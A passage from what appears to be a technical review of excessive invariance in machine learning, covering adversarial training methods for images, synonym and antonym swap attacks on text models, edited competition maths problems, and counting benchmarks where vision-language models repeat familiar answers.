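The results fit better with another reading, in which each image is labeled with the digit that the algorithm was aiming for. Most of the automated ℓ∞ images in the human study had not changed class, so the original label would have been right for many of them, and retraining with it should not have done much harm. Yet clean accuracy fell from 99.9% to 7.9%, which is worse than random guessing. We would expect such a drop if, for example, a 3 that still looked like a 3 was labeled 5. The adversarially trained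 network's robustness to sensitivity-based examples also fell, to 17.4%, although training it to keep the original label should have helped preserve that robustness. "Starting input" may therefore refer to the training digit that the algorithm uses as a template.

Neither label is safe. The original label is wrong whenever the redrawing succeeds, and the target label is wrong whenever it fails.

### Softening the target at large budgets

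Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, propose a method that needs no new human labels. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10 photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255, which is large enough that an altered image of a frog can look partly like a deer. With ordinary adversarial training, raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered a network's clean accuracy from 81.1% to 64.9%.

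Ideally, they want a model to keep its answer when the true class is unchanged and to follow the new class when it changes. They set no requirement for images that people can't classify. Since they can't check these goals without an oracle, they measure three other things:

- clean accuracy;
- robust accuracy at 8/255 against the strongest available attacks;
- robust accuracy at 16/255 against Square and RayS, two attacks that search without using the network's gradients and that, in their judgement, preserve the true class.

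None of these measures tests whether the model follows a new class.

Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT) starts with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and later raises it steadily to 16/255. Up to 12/255, it works much like TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the network's predictions for the original and perturbed images differ. Above 12/255, it alternates between two kinds of training step.

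One kind uses perturbations that should preserve the class. The attack maximises the network's loss minus a multiple of the LPIPS distance from the original, which discourages changes that alter what the picture shows. The usual version of LPIPS, based on an ordinary AlexNet, could not separate class-preserving attacks from class-changing ones, but a version based on an adversarially trained network could. Addepalli and colleagues therefore compute LPIPS with a running average of the network they are training. They also prove that some weight on LPIPS keeps the class unchanged, but the proof allows an arbitrarily large weight, with which the attack would hardly change the image, and it doesn't cover the weight they use.

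The other kind of step allows for a change of class. Let p(x) be the network's list of class probabilities for x. The method finds a perturbation δ₁ within a reference budget of at least 16/255 and clips it to the current budget to get δ₂. It then trains p(x + δ₂) to match

α · p(x) + (1 − α) · p(x + δ₁).

Attacks on robust networks tend to produce images that resemble the class the network predicts, so the second term is used to estimate what people would see. In the supplement, α falls from 1 to 0.8 as the perturbation budget grows from 12/255 to 16/255, but in the main text it rises.

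Suppose the network gives the original photograph a probability of 90% for "frog" and 5% for "deer", and gives the strongly perturbed version 20% and 70%. With α = 0.8, the target is 76% "frog" and 18% "deer", so the network may be less certain, but the target still favours "frog". The target can favour "deer" only if "frog" led by less than 25 percentage points on the original photograph, because the original contributes 0.8 times that lead and the perturbed version can offset at most 20 points. The loss therefore relaxes the requirement for a constant answer much more than it trains the network to follow a new class.

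The stand-in for the oracle also fails when the network is already too invariant, which is the case that matters most here. If the network still labels a picture of a deer "frog", p(x + δ₁) is also highest for "frog", so the target does not correct the error.

The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. GAMA is a strong gradient-based attack, and AWP (adversarial weight perturbation, used with TRADES) was the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

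| Training | Clean accuracy | GAMA at 8/255 | GAMA at 16/255 | Square at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 80.47% | 50.06% | 19.66% | 28.51% |
| OA-AT | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% | 31.16% |
| OA-AT without LPIPS or the mixed target | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% | 32.01% |
| The same, with the budget fixed at 16/255 | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% | 31.75% |

OA-AT beat AWP at both budgets with almost the same clean accuracy. The gains were greater on the larger WideResNet-34-10 network, where accuracy rose from 56.17% to 58.04% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and from 30.87% to 35.31% under Square and RayS combined at 16/255.

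The parts of OA-AT that imitate the oracle don't explain its advantage at 16/255, because removing them raises both scores there. They add 3 points of clean accuracy but reduce robustness somewhat. Gradually raising the perturbation budget adds another 5.5 points of clean accuracy. The lower GAMA score could be a good sign if the network now predicts the new class of some images whose true class the attack has changed, but it could also mean that the network is more fragile. Distinguishing these explanations would require human labels for the attacked images, which the study did not include.

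Addepalli and colleagues concluded from looking at examples that high-contrast photographs keep their class under larger perturbations than low-contrast ones. OA-AT's advantage over AWP was greater on high-contrast test images, which is encouraging because more of the perturbations to those images should be harmless. However, their assumption that attacks within 12/255 are imperceptible seems too generous, since Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid images at 8/255 when they attacked a much more robust network.

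### Measuring each image's distance from the model's boundary

No single budget suits every image, because the label-changing distance ε*(x) varies. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, give each image its own budget, based on its margin,

d(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) ≠ y }.

This has nearly the same form as ε*(x), but with the model f in place of the oracle O. It measures how much an image must change before the model's answer changes, which can be much more or much less than the distance to a real change of class.

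MMA stands for "max-margin adversarial". For each training image that the model classifies correctly, the method:

1. attacks the image with projected gradient descent at some starting budget;
2. searches along the direction of that attack, by repeated halving, for the point where the model's answer just changes;
3. trains the model on that point with the original label if it is closer than a cap, d_max, and otherwise leaves the margin alone.

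Images that the model misclassifies enter training unaltered. Ding and colleagues prove that lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point pushes the boundary away from the image. Lowering it at a fixed budget beyond the boundary doesn't always do so, which may be why ordinary adversarial training breaks down at large budgets. They compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, with these results:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 | Robust at 32/255 |
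|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 0.22% |
| Fixed budget of 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 1.54% |
| Fixed budget of 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 8.68% |
| MMA, cap of 20/255 | 86.56% | 46.89% | 16.55% | 0.43% |
| MMA, cap of 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 0.81% |

Setting the cap too high harms MMA much less than setting the fixed budget too high harms ordinary training. Ding and colleagues interpret this as MMA dropping robustness requirements that can't be met. The network trained with a fixed budget of 24/255 does have the best score at 32/255, but only because it behaves almost like a constant classifier.

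These scores all use the original labels. The cap is still a fixed distance someone has to choose, and if it exceeds ε*(x), the method can keep pushing the model's decision boundary beyond the true one.

### Adjusting each image's budget during training

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) starts from the problem that a perturbation can change an image's true class. In its example, a perturbation of 8/255 makes a CIFAR-10 bird look like a deer.

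The method starts with a few passes through the data at a budget of 8/255. It then attacks each image at a budget 1.9/255 above the image's current one. If the attack fails to change the network's answer, the image's budget goes up. If attacks at both the higher and the current budget succeed, it goes down. Each adjustment is a tenth of 1.9/255, so an image at 8/255 moves to 8.19/255 or 7.81/255. On CIFAR-10, the average budget settled near 11/255, with some images well above 8/255 and others below it.

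A ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 83.2% with a fixed budget to 87.3%, while its robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 42.4% to 41.2%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose from 51.0% to 62.7%. Its robust accuracy rose from 50.9% to 61.5% at 4/255 but fell from 35.8% to 22.7% at 16/255.

Balaji and colleagues also reported that photographs given small budgets were often ambiguous and seemed to change class when perturbed by 16/255, while those given large budgets kept a clear class. This observation is more relevant to invariance than the accuracy figures are, but it rests on the researchers' own view of sample images. They did not ask other people to label the images, and they did not test the networks on invariance-based examples.

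This method's weakness is that a successful attack doesn't mean the class has changed. Meaningless noise that fools the network will shrink the budget, even though the network should resist that noise. A network that is too invariant causes the opposite problem, because it gives the same answer when the class changes, so the method enlarges the budget.

The earlier example in the plane, where the true class is the sign of the first coordinate, shows how this could happen. Suppose a model classifies a point as positive whenever its first coordinate is above −0.2. The point (0.5, 0) has a label-changing distance of 0.5, but it is 0.7 from the model's boundary. Balaji and colleagues' method would let the budget grow towards 0.7. MMA training with a cap above 0.7 would train the model to classify (−0.2, 0) as positive, though its true class is negative. Training on (−0.5, 0), which is 0.3 from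 the model's boundary, pushes the boundary in the opposite direction, so the outcome depends on where the training points lie.

Chowdhury and Urner's adaptive radius avoids this feedback, because it depends only on the training data and not on the model.

### Reducing excessive margins

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training increases the margin to a network's decision boundary more than necessary in certain adversarial directions, which hurts accuracy. Their method, helper-based adversarial training, adds examples with wrong labels to the training data to counteract the increase. *Improving Adversarial Robustness* describes it as TRADES with an additional term in the loss.

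This approach comes close to treating excessive invariance directly, since an overly large margin can extend into another class. But "excessive" here means larger than is good for accuracy, not necessarily large enough to include pictures that people would put in another class. Training the network to change its answer on a perturbed picture may correct an invariance error if the picture now shows a new class, but may create a sensitivity error if it still shows the original one. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report better accuracy with no loss of robustness, but neither measure separates these two cases.

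*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also finds excessive margins and uses a second network, a "teacher", to guide the first towards a more moderate boundary. The paper also measures success by accuracy on unaltered images and robust accuracy. Researchers are still trying to balance those two scores, as in *Robust Alignment* (2026).

Rauter and colleagues recommend testing every new defence on invariance-based examples. Such a test would take little work for MMA training, because Ding and colleagues have published their MNIST models and Tramèr and colleagues have released their hand-made digits, so nobody would need to collect new labels.

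## Questions and texts edited so that the correct answer changes

Replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so invariance errors are much easier to produce on purpose in text than in pictures, where researchers usually need people to check whether an alteration has changed the true class. The number of words replaced, which is the usual distance for text, is a poor guide to whether the correct answer has changed.

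Chen and colleagues give an example from the website Quora, where a model has to decide whether two questions are duplicates. One question asks "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" and the other "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" BERT, a language model from 2018, labelled them duplicates with 92.2% confidence. The researchers then changed one word of the second question in two ways:

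- Synonym swap: "What's the difference between analog and digitized system?" The questions still mean roughly the same, but BERT now labelled them non-duplicates, with 92.3% confidence. This is a sensitivity error.
- Antonym swap: "What's the sameness between analog and digital system?" The questions now ask for opposite things, but BERT still labelled them duplicates, with 97.6% confidence. This is an invariance error.

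Each edit replaces one word, so the two altered questions are equally far from the original if we count changed words. Replacing three words with synonyms would move the question further than replacing one with an antonym, even though it would change the meaning less. The number of changed words is therefore an unreliable measure of change in meaning, just as pixel distance is for images.

### Earlier experiments with text

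In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng and colleagues (2018) used a method called input reduction, which repeatedly removes an unimportant word as long as the model's prediction stays the same. They applied it to tasks such as judging whether a review is positive and answering quiz questions. People were less accurate on the shortened texts, although the models kept their original predictions.

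Many of the shortened texts make no sense to a person, so they fall outside the strict definition of invariance-based examples, as do images turned into noise. Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to overconfidence and sensitivity to small changes. To reduce it, they trained models to spread their probabilities more evenly over the possible answers when a text had lost most of its words.

Welbl and colleagues studied an attack on reading models that fits the strict definition more closely in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (2020). Chen and colleagues describe the attack as changing names and other words chosen by part of speech. For example, a question about the date of a battle in France might become one about a battle in Spain. A model that still gave the date of the French battle would be making an invariance error.

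People are more reliable than automatic methods at editing a text so that its correct label changes. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik and colleagues (2019) had people revise existing texts until a different label was correct. The resulting pairs of similar texts with different labels can be used to test whether a model's prediction stays the same when it should change.

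One of their tasks was natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). A model trained on 500,000 ordinary sentence pairs was right on 90.4% of ordinary test pairs, but on only 74.3% of pairs with a revised hypothesis and 54.3% of pairs with a revised premise.

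The score for revised premises is probably lower because a model that reads both sentences can still rely too heavily on the hypothesis. A model that saw only the hypotheses still got 69% of ordinary test pairs right, because the wording of a hypothesis often gives away its label. Such a model cannot react to a change in the premise, so whenever it is right about the original pair, it makes an invariance error on the revised one.

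Training mostly on revised pairs raised accuracy on revised test pairs from 55.4% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary ones from 77.8% to 73.5%, compared with training on the same number of pairs (8,300) that were all ordinary. Accuracy doesn't show how many of the errors were invariance errors, because with three labels a model can abandon the old label and still choose the wrong new one.

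### Training against synonym and antonym swaps

Adversarial training on images can make a network more invariant. Chen and colleagues tested whether the same happens with text, using BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more robust pre-training. They call sensitivity errors "fickleness" and invariance errors "obstinacy".

Their synonym attack could replace any number of words. It treated words as synonyms if they had similar representations in GloVe, which represents each word as a list of numbers. Their antonym attack could replace only one word, using opposites from the dictionary-like database WordNet, and succeeded if the model kept its original prediction. The researchers attacked only pairs labelled "duplicate", "entailment" or "contradiction", so that the correct label was likely to change.

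The table compares ordinary training with two defences against synonym swaps, SAFER and A2T, and with a third method, BAT-Triplet. It shows how often each attack succeeded on MNLI, a collection of inference pairs. SAFER replaces words with random synonyms throughout training and can certify the result, while A2T is a form of conventional adversarial training.

| Training | BERT, synonym swaps | BERT, antonym swaps | RoBERTa, synonym swaps | RoBERTa, antonym swaps |
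|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| BAT-Triplet | 25.7% | 34.3% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

In all six combinations of model and dataset that Chen and colleagues report, SAFER made the models much less vulnerable to synonym swaps but more vulnerable to antonym swaps. Antonym attacks succeeded 2 to 11 percentage points more often than after ordinary training.

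Chen and colleagues' figures give little support to their claim that A2T has the same weakness. On MNLI, antonym attacks succeeded about as often after A2T as after ordinary training. On the Quora questions, their success rate against BERT fell from 44.9% with ordinary training to 36.3% with A2T. A2T also gave less protection against synonym swaps than SAFER did, so the trade-off may appear only when a defence is strong enough.

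SAFER's effect also depended on the type of edit. When the researchers added or removed a "not" instead of using an antonym, SAFER made the models more vulnerable on the Quora questions but not significantly so on MNLI.

Part of the trade-off could come from the synonym lists. GloVe calculates its numbers from the contexts words appear in, and opposites such as "hot" and "cold" often appear in similar contexts. If the lists included some opposites, SAFER would have directly trained the models to ignore the difference between them.

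The third method, Balanced Adversarial Training (BAT), uses both kinds of swap. It relies on contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent some inputs similarly and others differently. For each training text x, BAT makes a synonym version x_f and an antonym version x_o. If d is the distance between two texts in the model's internal representation, the triplet version of BAT adds this term to the ordinary loss:

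λ · max(0, d(x, x_f) + m − d(x, x_o)).

The margin m is how much further away the antonym version should be than the synonym version, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. Suppose m is 1, the synonym version is at distance 0.2 and the antonym version is at 0.3. The term is λ × (0.2 + 1 − 0.3) = 0.9λ. If training moves the synonym version to 0.1 and the antonym version to 0.9, the term falls to 0.2λ. A variant of this method, BAT-Pairwise, has separate terms for pulling synonym versions closer and pushing antonym versions away.

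BAT-Triplet reduced both errors compared with ordinary training, with almost no change in accuracy on unedited text, but it protected much less against synonym swaps than SAFER did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They present the method as a better balance between the two errors and do not claim that it eliminates the trade-off.

One weakness of the antonym scores is that nobody checked whether each swap changed the correct label. In one of the researchers' own examples, the premise is "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" and the hypothesis is that we should have some outdoor activities. Changing "great" to "bad" doesn't affect whether the premise supports the hypothesis. A model that keeps its answer is right, but the attack counts as successful.

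Second, BAT trains the model to represent the antonym version differently, without teaching it the new label. On MNLI, a model could resist the attack by changing "entailment" to "neutral" when the correct answer is "contradiction". The training and test swaps also use the same antonym database, so the results don't show how well the method would work against other changes of meaning.

### Competition problems with new answers

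A model that gets an edited question wrong makes an invariance error only if it gives the answer that was correct before the edit. A fall in accuracy therefore isn't enough to show excessive invariance, especially if the edit also made the question harder.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions. Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two versions of each problem. The original method still solves the "simple" version, but in the "hard" version a small change makes that method fail. Both versions have a different correct answer from the original problem, so either can reveal an invariance error.

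In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three are chosen at random. The task is to find the probability that the three are sitting next to each other. There are 120 possible groups of three, and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people speak in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second speaker can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbors can speak in either order, so 20 of the 720 possible orders meet the condition and the probability is 1/36.

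Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, sometimes reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12. It was right in half of 20 attempts, and this mistake accounted for 30% of the failures.

Huang and colleagues counted how many wrong answers matched the correct answer to the original problem. The table shows their counts as shares of all 279 problems.

| Model and version | Correct new answer | Answer to the original | New wrong answer |
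|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, simple | 95.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| o1-mini, hard | 78.5% | 3.2% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, simple | 91.0% | 0.7% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, hard | 78.1% | 3.6% | 18.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hard | 38.7% | 4.7% | 56.6% |

On the unedited problems, o1-mini scored 94.3%, about 16 points higher than on the hard versions. Only nine of its 60 errors on the hard versions repeated the original answer. Most of the drop therefore came from other wrong answers, which we would also expect if the edits had only made the problems harder.

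The strict count can miss cases where a model ignored the edit. One original problem asks for all integers that satisfy an equation. The hard version changes the equation and asks for only the smallest solution. In some attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but listed both solutions, 10 and 13, instead of just 10. This wrong answer differs from the original problem's answer, but o1-mini was still following the original instruction.

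Huang and colleagues read through 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% to memorisation of this broader kind, compared with 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are rough estimates from very few cases, and they depend on how the researchers interpreted the models' working. The strict count is more objective, although a wrong calculation can produce the original answer by chance.

Showing a model the original problem and its solution can make the confusion worse. With this help, o1-mini solved 24 hard problems that it had previously got wrong, but failed on 24 that it had previously got right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 57 answers but got 27 wrong that had been right before. The original solution can provide a useful technique, but it can also lead a model to apply that technique where it no longer works.

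### Familiar pictures with altered counts

Invariance errors are much more common when a model has to count parts of a familiar object. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures, on images such as a five-legged puma, a three-legged bird and an Adidas logo with four stripes. Other tests used flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and grids with one irregular cell.

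The five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. When asked to count or to judge an illusion in the edited pictures, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 2.12% on the animals. Overall, 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar but wrong answer that the researchers had specified in advance.

This test is close to a direct measurement of invariance errors. The models had learned the original answer and usually still gave it after the edit made it wrong. Leading questions can't explain the result, since the researchers asked only how many legs the animal had.

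Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the image-processing part of such models, and it counted the legs with 95.26% accuracy. A failure to detect the legs therefore doesn't explain the errors well either. The number of legs was available inside the models, much as the shape of a digit remained in the unused part of the invertible network.

A model can stop making an invariance error and still answer incorrectly. Removing the background from the pictures reduced familiar answers by nearly 41 points, to 35.12%, and raised average accuracy by 21 points, to 38.14%. Correct answers replaced about half of the lost familiar answers, and other wrong answers replaced the rest. Longer reasoning also made familiar answers less common, but without tools such as cropping and zooming, accuracy rose to only about 40% before falling again.

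The benchmark can be hard for people under time pressure, whose scores ranged from about 45% to 96%. Some pictures require counting many small items, such as the stripes on a flag or the rows of a Go board. A model might give the familiar number because it can't count that many items accurately.

### Results for 2026 models

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by keeping most of the counts small. They made 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four, and checked every pair by hand. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both from 2026.

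The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these figures come from a majority vote of 25 people per picture, so a typical individual may do worse. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, with 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the edited ones right. Gemma-4-31B, which anyone can download, scored highest on the edited pictures, with 64.6%.

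The table separates the three outcomes for both studies of altered counts.

| Test on edited pictures | Correct new answer | Familiar answer | New wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, whole picture | 17.1% | 75.7% | About 7% |
| Vo and colleagues, background removed | 38.1% | 35.1% | About 27% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues, multiple choice | 49.5% | 39.1% | 11.4% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues, open question | 46.8% | 39.3% | 13.9% |

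The last column is approximate for Vo and colleagues because their average accuracy includes some unaltered optical illusions, where the familiar answer is correct.

In the multiple-choice test, each question offered the correct count, the familiar count and two others. The familiar count made up 77% of the models' wrong answers, compared with the third expected if they had chosen wrong answers at random. The models did about as well without a list of options, so the multiple-choice format can't explain the result.

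Removing a part was more likely to cause an invariance error than adding one. The models gave the familiar count for 64% to 67% of pictures with a part missing, compared with 22% to 36% of those with a part added. This makes sense if a model recognises the animal and fills in the rest from what it knows, because a missing leg is then easier to overlook than an extra head.

Several remedies helped a little. Telling the models that some images were altered and that they should count only what was visible raised accuracy on edited pictures by 4.3 points. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted had the same average effect. For 14 models with accessible internals, Alzahrani and colleagues increased the attention given to the relevant parts of the picture. This added 3.3 points, which suggests that the models had information they weren't using.

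In the 2026 tests, the researchers normally switched off extended reasoning, which lets a model work through a question before answering. They tested it on only four of the downloadable models, where it raised average accuracy by 3.8 points. The two commercial models might also do better with it switched on, so 49.5% is not an estimate of the best that current systems can do.

The increase from 17% in 2025 to nearly 50% also doesn't show that models have become more accurate, because the two studies used different pictures and questions. A giraffe with five heads is easier to spot than one extra stripe on a flag. Measuring progress would require running the 2026 models on the 2025 pictures.

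*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) compares the accuracy of models from 2025 on original and edited pictures. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original pictures to 46.7% on the edited ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. Errors that followed prior knowledge, which the study separates from other errors, were especially common in questions about counting and fashion. Showing the original and edited pictures together helped many of the models but didn't reliably solve the problem.

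The evidence for mathematics is less clear. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for unedited problems from the MATH collection, listed Gemini 3 Pro first in January with 96.4%. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on it because scores are so close to the maximum, but those scores don't measure how the same models would handle edited problems.

The leaderboard Huang and colleagues maintain for the edited problems includes later reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but these are also from 2025. Newer models are much better at mathematics, so the accuracy gap on the hard versions has probably narrowed. It is an open question whether they still repeat the original answers as often. Testing this would only require running them on 279 problems and comparing their answers with the original solutions.

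### Whether the image trade-off applies

Chen and colleagues connect their work to that of Jacobsen, Tramèr and their colleagues. They use distance-oracle misalignment to explain the trade-off they found. The studies of mathematics and altered counts instead describe their results as memorisation or bias towards prior knowledge. In all of these studies, models that repeat an old answer are making invariance errors, but the causes may differ.

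None of these studies compared a model before and after training against sensitivity errors, so they give no reason to think that such training caused the mistakes. The familiar counts are a more obvious cause, because nearly every puma in a model's training data has four legs. The white dot planted in the digit images created a similar problem without any adversarial training.

Current models still make sensitivity errors too. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rewrites problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways that change how the text looks or reads. Models generally handled synonym substitutions well. Unusual sentence structures and visual encodings of the text caused more errors, with accuracy falling by an average of 47% for one Qwen3 model and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6.

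Those results can't be combined with MATH-Perturb's to look for a trade-off, because the models and problems are different. A proper test would involve training copies of one model to ignore harmless rewording to different degrees, then counting how often each copy repeats the old answer after an edit that changes the correct one. Chen and colleagues did this for BERT and RoBERTa, but there seems to be no equivalent for the much larger models now in use.
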